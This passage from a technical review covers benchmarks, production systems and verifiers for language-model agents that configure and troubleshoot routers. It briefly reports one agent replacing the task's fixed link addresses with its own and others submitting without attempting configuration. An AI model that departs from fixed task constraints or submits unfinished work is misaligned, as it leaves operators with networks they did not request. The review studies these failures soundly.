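Some agents lacked the necessary knowledge. One agent, asked to make RIP announce one summary prefix in place of several smaller ones, used a workaround from BGP and OSPF. It created static routes that discard traffic and redistributed them into RIP. The summary never appeared, and the redistribution disturbed the rest of the RIP configuration. Routers rejected 45.5% of the configuration and diagnostic actions that Qwen3-8B took with thinking turned off, compared with 2.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so gaps in knowledge were probably much more common in the smallest model.

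Other agents kept checking without making progress. One repeatedly inspected its BGP sessions and announced routes but never finished setting them up. Checking becomes a problem when an agent doesn't act on what it finds. It isn't bad in itself, since the DeepSeek agents spent more than half of their actions on it, leaving aside reading configurations and submitting. The number of runs that reached the turn limit is a poor measure of this failure to act, because some of those networks passed.

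The group calls a third pattern premature abandonment. In one run on a BGP task, the agent issued a malformed action on its first turn and submitted on its second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking submitted without attempting any configuration in 7.9% of runs, Qwen3-32B with thinking did so in 1.3%, and the other six never did.

Finally, some agents changed details that the task had fixed. In one MPLS task, an agent replaced the given link addresses, which began with 192.168, with its own addresses, which began with 10. The new addresses were consistent with each other, so the network might have worked, but it was not the one requested. A parser would accept such a configuration, but the topology checker in the loop of Mondal and colleagues would reject it. The Tsinghua group suggests a similar safeguard, in which software checks each proposed command against the task's fixed values before a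 router receives it.

### Safety at every step

NetConfArena's tests examine only the final network, but on a working network, a mistake that lasts two minutes is still an outage. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the intermediate states as well. Let s1, s2, ..., sT be the states of the network after each command, and C the constraints it must respect. A run is correct if sT meets the goal, and safe only if every state from s1 to sT satisfies C.

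The NetConfArena run above would probably fail a test of this kind. Aria could already reach P3, but lost the route in turn 5 and did not regain it until turn 10.

NetArena's routing tasks are simpler in other respects. Each network has one router connecting a few groups of hosts, and the agent repairs it with Linux commands instead of a vendor's configuration language. Software breaks the network in one of five ways, such as switching off forwarding, removing an address or adding a wrong route, and can combine two faults to make the task harder. The agent sees which hosts can ping each other and issues one command at a time. The prompt includes an instruction not to break working connections, but some agents broke them by assigning wrong addresses.

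Zhou and colleagues also tested data-centre planning and access rules for services running in containers. Across all three applications, the agents' average correctness was 24%, and the best agent scored below 60%. The tests used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

The more durable lesson concerns sample size. NetArena generates new tasks on demand, so Zhou and colleagues could compare small tests with large ones. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of N tasks, the 95% margin of error is

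1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

If an agent passes half its tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 8 percentage points with 150 tasks and about 2 with 2,000. Two agents had similar correctness and safety scores on 150 of the container tasks, but on 2,000, one of them, based on GPT-4o, was noticeably less safe. Many of the results on router configuration come from fewer than 250 tasks, which is enough to tell a good agent from a poor one but not to detect a small difference in how often two agents do damage.

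### Diagnosis without repair

An agent has to find the fault in a running network before it can repair it. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tests only this first step. Its benchmark, NIKA, contains 640 incidents built from 54 kinds of problem, including misconfigurations, broken links, overloaded devices and attacks. The agent investigates an emulated network with more than 30 tools and must decide whether something is wrong, which device and component are responsible, and what the cause is. Three models each attempted 150 of the incidents twice.

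| Model | Fault detected | Location correct | Cause correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 359 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 243 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 176 seconds |

GPT-5 detected most faults but identified the cause of only slightly more than half. It located 97% of link failures, which have obvious symptoms, but only 58% of problems caused by overloaded resources. For overloaded resources, it tended to give a vague explanation such as an unstable link, even when the error counters indicated a more specific cause. Faults also became harder to locate and explain as networks grew from about 11 devices to about 100, while detection rates hardly changed. Since every incident seems to involve a real fault, the detection scores don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy network.

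NIKA does not yet score repairs, partly because even a correct repair can disrupt the network while someone applies it. Its developers plan to add Batfish so that agents can check a proposed repair against a model of the network before applying it. NIKA's agents have to gather evidence themselves, much as an engineer does after receiving a complaint, whereas the models in Cornetto started with Batfish's list of violated properties.

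### What emulation reveals and what it misses

A static verifier could easily miss several events in the 19-turn run. Core and Eason rejected commands that broke the vendor's grammar, whereas Batfish may ignore a line it does not recognise. Core also replaced one offset list with another. A verifier that received both commands in a file would predict the replacement only if its developers had modelled that behaviour.

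Batfish calculates the stable state directly, but real routers take time to reach it. Emulation is more realistic because it includes this delay, but a check that runs too early can show routes that are about to disappear, so a correct configuration can fail. The agent in the example twice waited 30 seconds for its changes to spread before it looked at the routes.

Emulation can also settle questions about how a vendor's routers behave. Some Cisco routers seemed to merge separate "match community" lines into one, which would have changed the effect of GPT-4's faulty no-transit filter in 2023. Loading the filter onto those routers' software version and sending it a route tagged with a community would show whether that version merges the lines. Researchers also compare verifiers' predictions with the behaviour of emulated routers to find mistakes in the verifiers.

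Emulation has narrow coverage because each run tests only one combination of links and announcements. In the finished RIP network, for example, Eason refuses every route to P3, so it can't pass one on to a neighbour. If the link between Core and Aria fails, Aria loses P3, even though a working path still exists through Eason and Brick. This follows from the request rather than from an error by the agent, but an operator might well want to know about it. No test with all four links up can reveal the problem. Batfish could if someone simulated the failure, and a tool like Minesweeper could search every combination of failures if it supported RIP.

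The tests also cover only the behaviour someone thought to check. NetConfArena checks for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly prohibits it. The Tsinghua group acknowledges that a network could pass while leaking routes or breaking connections outside the task, and it plans to add formal verification tools to its tests. Passing both kinds of check would be stronger evidence for a configuration than passing either alone, because the emulator would test the vendor's software and the verifier would cover conditions nobody had emulated.

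Emulated networks lack some of the difficulties of working ones. NIKA's developers note that emulation can't reproduce faults that depend on special hardware or very high speeds. Zhou and colleagues add unreliable measurements, gradual changes in the network and hidden dependencies between systems, and they do not treat success in an emulator as proof that an agent is ready for deployment.

### Alibaba's BiAn

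Reports from operators could in principle fill this gap. The most detailed one comes from Alibaba Cloud, whose network connects 87 data centres. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, a system that helps engineers find the device responsible for an incident but does not write configurations.

In a typical week, fixed rules automatically resolve 2,377 anomalies in Alibaba's network, and engineers investigate another 202. One incident can produce more than a gigabyte of alerts. In one case, engineers isolated a faulty router 22 minutes after the first alert, and identifying the router took nearly 19 of those minutes. A tool that speeds up only the search can therefore save much of the total time, even if it has no authority to change the network.

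BiAn starts with a short list of suspect devices, typically six, from the existing monitoring system. Language models summarise the alerts for each device, analyse them according to the engineers' standard procedures, and combine the results with the network's topology and the order of events. BiAn then outputs a ranked list of devices with explanations, which no formal verifier checks. Engineers review the explanations, can move on to the next device if the top-ranked one is not at fault, and make the final decision on any action.

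After BiAn had been in use for ten months, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reported that it had reduced the time to find the root cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. On past cases collected over 17 months, it was 9.2% more accurate than their baseline method. NIKA's developers report that BiAn identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. This result is not comparable with GPT-5's 68.7% on NIKA, because BiAn chooses from a handful of suspect devices and follows procedures written for one company's network, while NIKA's agents have to search an unfamiliar network from the beginning.

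### ByteDance's NetAssistant and Meta's Confucius

NetAssistant supports on-call engineers at ByteDance. According to the Alibaba team, the system recognises the kind of diagnosis a user requests and follows a predefined workflow to answer. The language model therefore only interprets the question, and the engineer does the investigating. The team's description does not mention model-written configurations or an approval process for changes, and it includes no figures for accuracy or time saved.

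Meta's Confucius has a wider scope. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for building network-management applications. It represents each job as a graph of steps, connects several language models to Meta's existing tools, and standardizes how people and models interact. For critical operations, it uses Meta's existing network validation methods and adds its own checks to prevent regressions.

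Meta's framework is the nearest of the three to a correction loop in production, but how near is unclear because the published abstract does not specify whether the models write router configurations, what properties the validation covers, or whether a person approves each change. The reported results are two years of operation and more than 60 applications. They show that Meta's engineers found the framework useful enough to keep, but they don't measure how often a model proposed a harmful change or how many such changes the validation caught.

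### Who approves a change

The division of labour at Alibaba fits a broader pattern. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a survey led by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, found that language models increasingly interpret requests, gather evidence and draft changes, while other systems control execution. Those systems include verifiers, permission checks, rollback procedures and the operator's normal approval process. The survey treats the authority to act separately from skill: a system may only advise, may act after a person approves, or may act alone within set limits. A better model does not by itself justify giving the system more authority.

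Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer can't judge the change. Several engineers had reviewed the change that caused Cloudflare's 2022 outage. An Internet-Draft from the IETF (2026), the body that standardises Internet protocols, includes among its open questions how to make approval "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation" and how to present validation results and risks so that operators can make an informed decision. For that, a reviewer needs to know which conditions the check covered, as well as whether the configuration passed.

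Operators choose what to publish and have little reason to describe systems they tried and abandoned. Wang and colleagues, who developed NIKA, complain that all three companies tested their systems privately, released no data and disclosed little about the incidents they used. Outsiders can't repeat the tests or find out whether the same design would work on another network.

Public outage reports are an unreliable count of language models' mistakes, because an operator can explain what was wrong with a configuration without disclosing who or what wrote it. Zhou and colleagues cite Meta's worldwide outage of October 2021 as an example of the damage that faulty changes to backbone routers can do, but they do not attribute those changes to a language model.

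## Passing a check against the wrong or incomplete specification

Verifiers sometimes model routers incorrectly, but even one with a perfect model would accept some harmful configurations, because it checks only the properties someone has specified. Some kinds of error require a more detailed specification to catch than others.

| Kind of error | Example | Check that catches it | What the check needs to be told |
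|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A route map names a community value where the language requires a community list | Parser | Nothing about the network |
| Topology | A neighbour has the wrong AS number | Topology checker | The links, addresses and AS numbers |
| Local policy | A filter drops routes with all four labels instead of any of them | Symbolic search of the route map | Which routes this route map must permit, deny or change |
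| Network-wide policy | One provider's traffic crosses the network to another provider | Simulation or proof | The property and, for a simulation, the failed links and outside announcements |
| Unstated intent | A new rule overrides an old one that the operator wanted to keep | None | A wish that nobody has written down |

Batfish caught GPT-4's faulty no-transit filter in 2023 only because Mondal and colleagues had specified which routes it must stop.

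### One request, several configurations

Route maps and access lists apply the first rule that matches, so the effect of a new rule depends on where it goes. Requests in English often leave this out. Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, built a prototype called Clarify that asks the user. Their example starts with this route map, shown here with more descriptive list names:

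```
ip as-path access-list ORIGIN-32 permit _32$
!
route-map ISP_OUT deny 10
 match as-path ORIGIN-32
route-map ISP_OUT deny 20
 match ip address prefix-list BLOCKED
route-map ISP_OUT permit 30
 match local-preference 300
```

Clause 10 denies routes that originate in AS 32, clause 20 denies certain prefixes, and clause 30 permits routes with a local preference of 300. The user wants to permit routes for 100.0.0.0/16, and for blocks inside it no smaller than a /23, if they have the community 300:3. The router should set their MED to 55.

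GPT-4 writes the new clause without seeing the existing route map. In a separate call, it turns the request into a formal specification, which the user reads and approves. Batfish then searches for any route that the clause handles differently than the specification requires. If GPT-4 misread the request in the same way both times, Batfish would find no difference. Only the user could catch the error, by reading the specification, which is short at least for a single clause.

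The finished clause could go in any of four places. Two rules overlap if at least one route matches both, and the new clause overlaps with clauses 10 and 30. It doesn't overlap with clause 20, because BLOCKED contains nothing inside 100.0.0.0/16. The four places therefore produce three different behaviours for routes that match the new clause:

| Position of the new clause | Route from AS 32 | Other route with local preference 300 | Any other route |
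|---|---|---|---|
| Before clause 10 | Permitted, MED 55 | Permitted, MED 55 | Permitted, MED 55 |
| Just before or after clause 20 | Denied | Permitted, MED 55 | Permitted, MED 55 |
| After clause 30 | Denied | Permitted, MED unchanged | Permitted, MED 55 |

To compare two positions for the new clause, Clarify gives both versions of the route map to Batfish, which searches for a route that they treat differently. For the first and last positions, Batfish found a route for 100.0.0.0/16 from AS 32 with the community 300:3 and a local preference of 100. If the new clause is at the top, it matches first and permits the route with a MED of 55, but if it is at the bottom, clause 10 matches first and denies the route. Clarify shows the user the route and both outcomes and asks which outcome is right, so the user can answer without reading the route map.

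Clarify's prototype tries placing the new clause only at the top or the bottom. An operator who wants to keep blocking AS 32 but set the MED on every other matching route needs the clause in the middle. If the operator answered "deny", Clarify would put the clause at the bottom, and routes with a local preference of 300 would keep their old MED.

Mondal and colleagues describe a full algorithm that would consider every position for the new rule. It lists the existing rules that overlap with the new one, and the user answers a question about the middle rule in the list. Each answer eliminates half of the list. With k overlapping rules there are at most k + 1 different positions, so the user answers about log₂(k + 1) questions, or seven for 100 overlapping rules.

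The algorithm assumes that a single position gives the user what they want. An operator might want the new clause to override the block on AS 32 but not affect routes with a local preference of 300. The clause would then have to come both before clause 10 and after clause 30. The search wouldn't detect this conflict, because the operator's first answer, whichever clause it concerned, would rule out the position that the other clause requires.

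In the evaluation, Mondal and colleagues built the policies of three routers in an invented network, one clause at a time. Among other requirements, the network had to keep two internet providers from reaching each other through it. The 14 route maps took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every clause correctly the first time, so the correction loop was not needed. In 2023, GPT-4 had failed to write a whole filter for a similar policy, which suggests that asking for one clause at a time helps. But people still had to divide the policy among the routers and answer the questions. Mondal and colleagues call the work a toy demonstration and say it needs trials with real operators.

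### How common overlaps are

Mondal and colleagues also counted overlaps in the networks of a large cloud provider and a university. For access lists, they counted only pairs of rules with opposite actions. For route maps, they counted every overlapping pair, which overstates the number of conflicts.

| Lists examined | With overlaps | With more than 20 overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 237 cloud access lists | 69 (29%) | 48 |
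| 800 cloud route maps | 140 (17.5%) | 3 |
| 11,088 campus access lists | 37.7% | 27% of those with overlaps |
| 169 campus route maps | 2 (1.2%) | Not given |

One cloud access list had more than 100 overlapping pairs. Many overlaps are harmless, such as a specific permission followed by a rule that denies everything else. Excluding pairs in which one rule is a special case of the other lowers the campus figure for access lists from 37.7% to about 18.6%. These counts measure how often a rule's position could matter, but measuring how often actual requests are ambiguous would require a record of requests. Still, the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also identifies overlapping rules and unstated priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity.

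Overlap alone is a poor test for conflicts between rules in an access list. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list that first denies all traffic from data centre DC2 to DC3 and then permits web traffic from anywhere to DC3. A new rule that denies all traffic from DC2 overlaps with the permission but doesn't change which traffic reaches DC3, because the first rule already blocks traffic from DC2. The paper's system, Xumi, therefore works out which traffic reaches each rule and checks that the traffic passes through that router. Skipping these steps reduced the accuracy of conflict detection by about 70%.

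When Xumi finds a real conflict, the operator states in English which traffic should keep its old treatment, and a language model turns the answer into additional rules. This could handle combinations that no single position can, because the operator can protect any existing rule, wherever it is in the list. It also depends on the model translating the answer correctly. Before any human feedback, Xumi with GPT-4o correctly interpreted 98.5% of requests for a campus network and 90% for a cloud network.

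Ding and colleagues considered using Batfish to detect conflicts but rejected the idea. A reachability check can stop at the first place where traffic fails to get through, but the operator needs to see every conflict before choosing a resolution, because resolving one can create another. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) investigates whether a model's uncertainty can also serve as a warning, by identifying risky translations and the ambiguous parts of a configuration before verification.

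### Where specifications come from

In a translation task, the old file is the specification, including its mistakes. If the university with the two mismatched routers had replaced the correct configuration with a translation of the faulty one, Campion would have passed the translation only if it reproduced the fault.

For a network that already works, software can extract the specification from its behaviour. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues write in *Config2Spec* that this is useful because operators are reluctant to write formal specifications and "often do not even know what these specifications are". Their tool takes the network's configurations and a limit on failures, such as two broken links, and produces a set of policies.

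As in Cornetto, some mined properties hold only by accident. Requiring properties to hold under link failures removes some of these, such as a path that exists only while every link is up. A leak caused by a missing filter stays in the specification, because the filter is missing whichever links fail. A checker using that specification would count fixing the leak as a regression.

*Concord* (Beckett, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead learns rules, including relationships between settings, from the text of example configurations. It checks new or changed files against these rules and points to the lines that break them. It needs no model of routing protocols, and a cloud-based configuration service has used it. However, if all the examples share a mistake, it can learn that mistake as a rule.

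The remaining option is to write the specification. A language model can do this from an English request, as GPT-4 did in NETBUDDY, but then someone has to check the specification too. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, tested how much of that work a simple program can do. They had seven small language models translate requests into formal requirements and applied what they call intrinsic checks. If P(x, y) means that y is a correct translation of request x, an intrinsic check Q satisfies

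P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)

A translation that fails the check must be wrong, but one that passes may be wrong as well.

The check required every location and prefix in the translation to appear in the request, and the number of rules to roughly match the number of requirements. Suppose a request is for Barcelona to reach 100.0.9.0/24 and Geneva to reach 100.0.4.0/24. A translation that swapped the two prefixes would meet both conditions. In the experiment, 5.6% of the translations that passed the check were wrong, so a verifier could then enforce requirements that nobody had made.

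Contradictions are easier to catch because they are visible in the request itself. A short program that checked whether a request described the same location and prefix as both reachable and unreachable produced no false accepts on 500 test cases. The requests came from NetConfEval, whose wording is regular enough for a program to parse, so operators' own requests would probably be harder to check.

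### Design rules in Axiom

Engineers can write rules about how the network should work as well as what it should achieve. *AXIOM* (Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) presents a language for such rules and a program that checks configurations against them. Its first example concerns the sessions over which routers inside one autonomous system share BGP routes. In a full-mesh design, every router has a session with every other.

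The rules for a full mesh fit in about 20 lines. They record each router's addresses and AS number, and match each configured neighbour address to the router that owns it. They require the two routers' AS numbers to agree and every pair of routers in the AS to have a session. If someone adds a router r3 and connects it to r1 but not to r2, Axiom reports that the session between r2 and r3 is missing. A check of behaviour would report only that routes from one router don't reach the other, and an engineer would have to find out why.

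Axiom is fast because it reads the configuration text and doesn't compute the network's routes. Schneider and Vanbever generated more than 4.5 million lines of configuration for a network of 754 routers with a full mesh. Using 140 lines of rules, Axiom checked the configurations in about five seconds. Batfish took 12 minutes to parse the files and another three to simulate the network. The two tools check different things, so the comparison shows how much time an engineer saves by committing to a design. A correct design can also guarantee a property for every failure that leaves the network connected, which a single simulation can't.

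The drawback is that Axiom treats the design as correct. If the design lets one customer see another's traffic, every configuration that passes will too. Axiom also rejects configurations that achieve the design's result in another way. In many large networks, a few routers called route reflectors pass routes on to the others, so most pairs of routers don't need a session. If a language model converted a full mesh to use route reflectors, the configuration would fail the full-mesh rules even if all traffic still arrived. An operator may welcome the rejection, since an unrequested redesign is hard to maintain, but must rewrite the rules before making the change on purpose.

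Schneider and Vanbever propose using Axiom to check language models' edits, but they have not yet tested this. Axiom is currently weak in areas where models have made some of their most persistent errors. Rules about route maps are awkward to write because Axiom's language has no convenient way to express that the first matching clause applies. Axiom also can't interpret the patterns in AS-path filters, such as "_32$" in the ISP_OUT example.

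### Lines that no property mentions

Most properties in these studies concern routes and packets, but a configuration also determines where a router gets the time, who can log in to it, and how monitoring software reads its counters. If a language model omits the time server, traffic takes the same paths and a routing check passes. The router's clock may then drift, which makes its logs hard to match with those of other routers after an incident. Removing the restriction on remote logins could expose the router to attack without affecting customer traffic.

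Campion would not have caught a missing time server in the 2023 translation experiment, because the researchers had deliberately excluded such features. Axiom can match any command in the file, so an engineer could write rules to cover these features, but only the ones the engineer thinks of.

A language model can look for problems that nobody has specified. Jiang, Gember-Jacobson and Feamster (2024), in *CAIP*, had GPT-4o review configurations one line at a time. For each line, software finds related parts of the configuration: neighbouring settings, similar settings elsewhere, and the definitions of any names the line uses. The model first receives the line alone, then requests whichever of these parts it needs before deciding whether there is an error. This avoids giving the model the whole file or splitting the file into sections that separate related lines.

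To test CAIP, Jiang and colleagues introduced an error into each of 16 correct lines from the Juniper configurations of Internet2, a research network. They compared CAIP with Batfish, Ciri and Diffy. Ciri gives a language model the configuration file in separate sections, and Diffy flags departures from patterns it has learned.

| Errors introduced | CAIP | Ciri | Batfish | Diffy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
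| 4 syntax errors | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 values out of range | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 conflicts or faulty references | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

None of the tools raised a false alarm on the 16 original lines. However, the reported CAIP results come from prompts that told the model which kind of error to look for. Jiang and colleagues report that a general prompt also succeeded but give no separate figures. Batfish's score appears to reflect its built-in checks, such as the search for undefined policies, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it performs with a good specification.

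Three of the six model explanations that Jiang and colleagues print describe a different fault from the one in the label. For example, the explanation for a missing brace is about packet sizes. These mismatches may be mistakes in the table, but if they aren't, the model sometimes received credit for flagging the right line for the wrong reason.

The second test used 11 real configuration files from a campus network, about 6% of its devices. With a general request to look for errors, CAIP reported 19 problems, and experts judged all of them valid or justifiable:

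- two subnet masks of 255.255.253.0, which are invalid because a mask in binary must be a row of ones followed only by zeros, and 253 is 11111101;
- 14 uses of the misspelt name "smnpread" in the settings for SNMP, a monitoring protocol;
- one outdated algorithm for setting up encrypted logins;
- two rate limits with values of zero, whose effect the documentation doesn't explain.

Only the subnet masks were serious. The misspelling was consistent, so it caused no malfunction, and a tool that learns from patterns might have classified it as normal. A check for lost connections would also have missed it. CAIP helped by applying general knowledge of what configurations usually look like to lines that no one had written a property for.

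CAIP did worse when the operators used it to find wrong VLAN assignments, which place traffic in the wrong local network. It reported six, but only two were errors, and the other four were deliberate exceptions for particular routers. The operators' own consistency checker, which uses no language model, gave the same results.

Nobody knew how many errors the 11 files contained, so the study can't show how many CAIP missed. Unlike a symbolic search, a language model doesn't rule out any definite set of cases when it finds nothing wrong with a line. A newer model would probably find more errors, but a clean result would still not be a proof. It might also overlook the same things as the model that drafted the configuration, especially if they are the same model.

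Some of a reviewer's findings can become permanent checks. After an expert confirms that 255.255.253.0 is invalid, a short program can test every mask in the network without a language model. The VLAN exceptions are harder to check because the files record the unusual setting but not the reason for it. Until an operator writes that reason down, neither a program nor a model can reliably tell an exception from a mistake.

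## Tests of the verifiers themselves

A configuration can meet a complete and correct specification in Batfish and still misbehave on a router, because Batfish predicts behaviour from its own model of the router's software. Where that model is wrong, Batfish can miss a fault, and the correction loop then stops and delivers the faulty draft. Batfish can also report a fault that doesn't exist, and the language model then has to change a correct draft.

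### A missing access list that Batfish overlooked

Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, describe a network in which a backbone connects several zones. Zone 51 contains critical systems with addresses in 200.51.0.0/24, which no other zone may reach. An access list on each zone's border router enforces this, but someone has forgotten the list in zone 10. That router's configuration also contains a line left over from an earlier design:

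```
router bgp 10
 aggregate-address 128.0.0.0 128.0.0.0
```

The line makes the router announce the block 128.0.0.0/1, which covers half of all addresses, if the router has a BGP route to any smaller block inside it. While the router announces the block, it also has a null route, which discards packets for any address in the block that lacks a more specific route. Zone 10's router has no BGP route inside the block, so on a real Cisco router the line does nothing. Packets for zone 51 follow the default route to the backbone and arrive.

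Batfish activated the announcement because of a non-BGP route. Its simulated router then discarded the packets, and Batfish reported that zone 51 was isolated.

If a language model had revised zone 10's configuration, kept the old line and left out the access list, a loop that checked for isolation would have accepted the draft. The specification would have been right, and only a better model of the router could have produced a counterexample.

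### How Metha finds such errors

Metha generates configurations, loads each one into both a verifier and a virtual network running Cisco or Juniper software, and compares the routing tables. There are too many configurations to test them all, so Metha uses only three values for each numeric setting (the smallest, the largest and one in between) and ensures that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test. When the tables differ, it removes commands until it has the smallest configuration that still produces the difference.

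Birkner and colleagues tested Batfish and two research tools, and found 62 errors, 59 of which the tools' developers confirmed. Batfish had 29. Five of these caused crashes, and the other 24 were silent, meaning that Batfish gave a wrong result without any warning. Four of its errors show what can go wrong:

| Cisco command | Error in Batfish's model | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of prefixes a neighbour may announce | The session stays up when the neighbour exceeds the limit | Batfish reports a lost destination as reachable |
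| The "no-export" community on a static route passed into BGP | The router still announces the route to outside neighbours | Batfish reports an unreachable destination as reachable |
| A maximum OSPF cost, which steers traffic away from a router | The cost also applies to links that should keep their old cost | A router that still carries traffic looks safe to restart |
| A summary of routes between OSPF areas | The null route that goes with the summary is missing | Batfish reports a routing loop that doesn't exist |

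In the main comparison, Metha found 20 errors in Batfish with 1,794 tests on four routers. A generator that followed only the grammar of the configuration language found three errors with the same number of tests. Many of its files referred to route maps that did not exist or gave neighbours mismatched addresses, so the routers had few routes to compute.

The count of 29 is out of date, because the tests used a 2020 version of Batfish and its developers have probably fixed many of the errors since. It is also incomplete, because the tests covered only static routes, OSPF, BGP and route maps.

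### Batfish's own tests

Brown and colleagues, who develop Batfish, report that most of its wrong results came from unusual combinations of commands whose effects the vendor had not documented. Differences between versions of a vendor's software were rarely the cause. Language models may write such combinations more often than engineers who start from a vendor's template, but no one seems to have measured this.

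Since 2019, the developers have looked for these cases in advance. They build small emulated networks that use recommended configurations and deliberate departures from them. They then record the routes and the results of ping and traceroute, and compare these with Batfish's predictions. They can do the same with data from a live network when a new user adopts Batfish, and they repeat all the comparisons daily to catch mistakes in new code.

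Batfish also has one program that analyses sets of packets and another that traces a single packet, and the developers check them against each other. This has exposed errors in complex features such as address translation. The comparison can't expose an error in the forwarding tables, because both programs start from the same tables.

Users now rarely report modelling errors, though Brown and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that the model matches reality. They add that even a flawed model can find serious errors. That is a good defence when an engineer uses Batfish to look for faults, since the engineer can confirm each one by reading the configuration. It is weaker for a correction loop, which stops when Batfish reports no faults.

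Some engineers have begun to prefer syntax that Batfish supports when they design a network. A correction loop would push a language model toward the same syntax, since it would keep returning drafts that contain anything unsupported. Batfish could then check more of the file, but the model might also drop a feature that the router supports and the operator needs.

### Emulated routers in place of a model

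Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, propose to stop modelling routers. Most of them work at Google, which tried and failed to apply Batfish to its global network between 2017 and 2021. In 2025 they tried again with 1,500 configurations from working routers, and Batfish could not parse any of them because they all used features it did not support.

Their survey of 30 network engineers suggests that this is a common obstacle. Two thirds had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried to use it. Among those who knew the tools, 74% named missing protocols or features as a barrier. The sample was small and came from online forums and personal referrals. Batfish does work on some large networks, including one of 2,735 devices that Brown and colleagues analysed, so its usefulness depends heavily on which features a network uses.

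One of the errors that Krentsel and colleagues found would cause a false alarm. They connected three Arista routers in a line and configured their ports like this:

```
interface Ethernet2
 ip address 100.64.0.1/31
 no switchport
```

The last line, "no switchport", turns a switch port into a routed port, which can have an address. Arista's software accepts the address line before or after it, but Batfish ignored the address because it came first. Batfish also rejected a valid line that enabled the routing protocol. It therefore reported that the second router could not reach the first, although all three routers could reach each other in emulation.

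If a language model had written these files, the loop would have returned a report of lost connectivity for a correct draft. The model might have harmlessly swapped the two lines, or it might have introduced a real fault by changing the routing to fix the reported one.

The proposed alternative replaces Batfish's parser and its simulation of routing protocols with an emulator, which runs the vendors' own software in containers until the routes settle. A program then copies the forwarding tables into Batfish, which analyses all possible packets as before. A single run can miss outcomes that occur only when routers exchange messages in a different order.

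Emulation takes more time and computing power than parsing a file. The emulator took 12 to 17 minutes to start a copy of 30 routers from Google's network, with millions of routes from each outside neighbour, and the routes then took about three minutes to settle. A correction loop would start the emulator once but wait for the routes to settle after every redraft.

Testing link failures takes more time, because each run covers only one combination of failed links. In a network with 20 links, there are 210 ways for one or two links to fail. At three minutes each, running all of them would take 10.5 hours of emulation, and Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic models handle such searches better. Faster emulators shorten each run but don't reduce the number of combinations. The one in *REAL* (2026) emulated a network of 1,000 nodes four times as fast as the best existing simulation.

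### Testing a verifier with two queries

Protogeros and colleagues want to keep symbolic models and use language models to extend them. In their experiment, described earlier as an example of counterexample-guided synthesis, a coding agent edits a verifier until the verifier's predictions match those of an oracle, a trusted source of correct routes.

The comparison isn't straightforward, because the oracle computes one set of routes for one environment, whereas the verifier has a logical formula that covers all environments. Let N be that formula, e the environment of the test, and RT the routes that the oracle returns. For each route r in RT, let r# be the matching unknown in the formula. Two queries to a solver then compare them:

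1. N ∧ e ∧ (r = r# for every r in RT) should have a solution.
2. N ∧ e ∧ (r ≠ r# for at least one r in RT) should have no solution.

Suppose the oracle's router sends traffic for some prefix to neighbour B. If the formula allows only neighbour C, the first query has no solution, so the verifier rules out something that really happens and could miss a fault that occurs when traffic goes through B. If the formula allows both B and C, the first query has a solution, but so does the second, with traffic going through C. The verifier could then report a fault that can't occur. The formula agrees with the oracle only if the first query has a solution and the second has none. The method assumes that the network has one stable outcome.

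### Three features added by language models

The starting point was a verifier of about 3,000 lines that handled BGP and simple shortest-path routing. The coding agent, based on either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, had to add three features:

- OSPF areas;
- BGP route reflection;
- L3VPN over EVPN, a way to carry several separate private networks across a shared backbone.

A second agent, always based on Opus 4.8, read the new code after each round and wrote tests meant to break it. A run ended when the verifier passed every test and the second agent had no more tests to propose.

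| Feature | Oracle | Coding model | Tests at start and end | Rounds | Cost | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Batfish | Opus 4.8 | 316, 544 | 7 | $41.80 | 288 |
| OSPF areas | Batfish | Sonnet 5 | 316, 648 | 9 | $35.80 | 275 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | Opus 4.8 | 484, 600 | 5 | $30.10 | 85 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | Sonnet 5 | 484, 600 | 4 | $18.70 | 152 |
| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated FRRouting | Opus 4.8 | 508, 596 | 13 | $37.20 | 1,162 |
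| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated FRRouting | Sonnet 5 | 508, 582 | 11 | $25.00 | 1,060 |

All six runs ended with every test passing and together cost less than $190. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed on every feature.

The original verifier failed 100 of the first 316 tests for OSPF areas, as expected, because it lacked that feature. After the agent repaired those failures, new tests aimed at the repaired code exposed more errors. Protogeros and colleagues report this pattern for every run, but their table lists no failing round for Sonnet on route reflection. The table is consistent with their report only if it omits failures that the agent repaired within a round.

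### Agreement with Batfish or with routers

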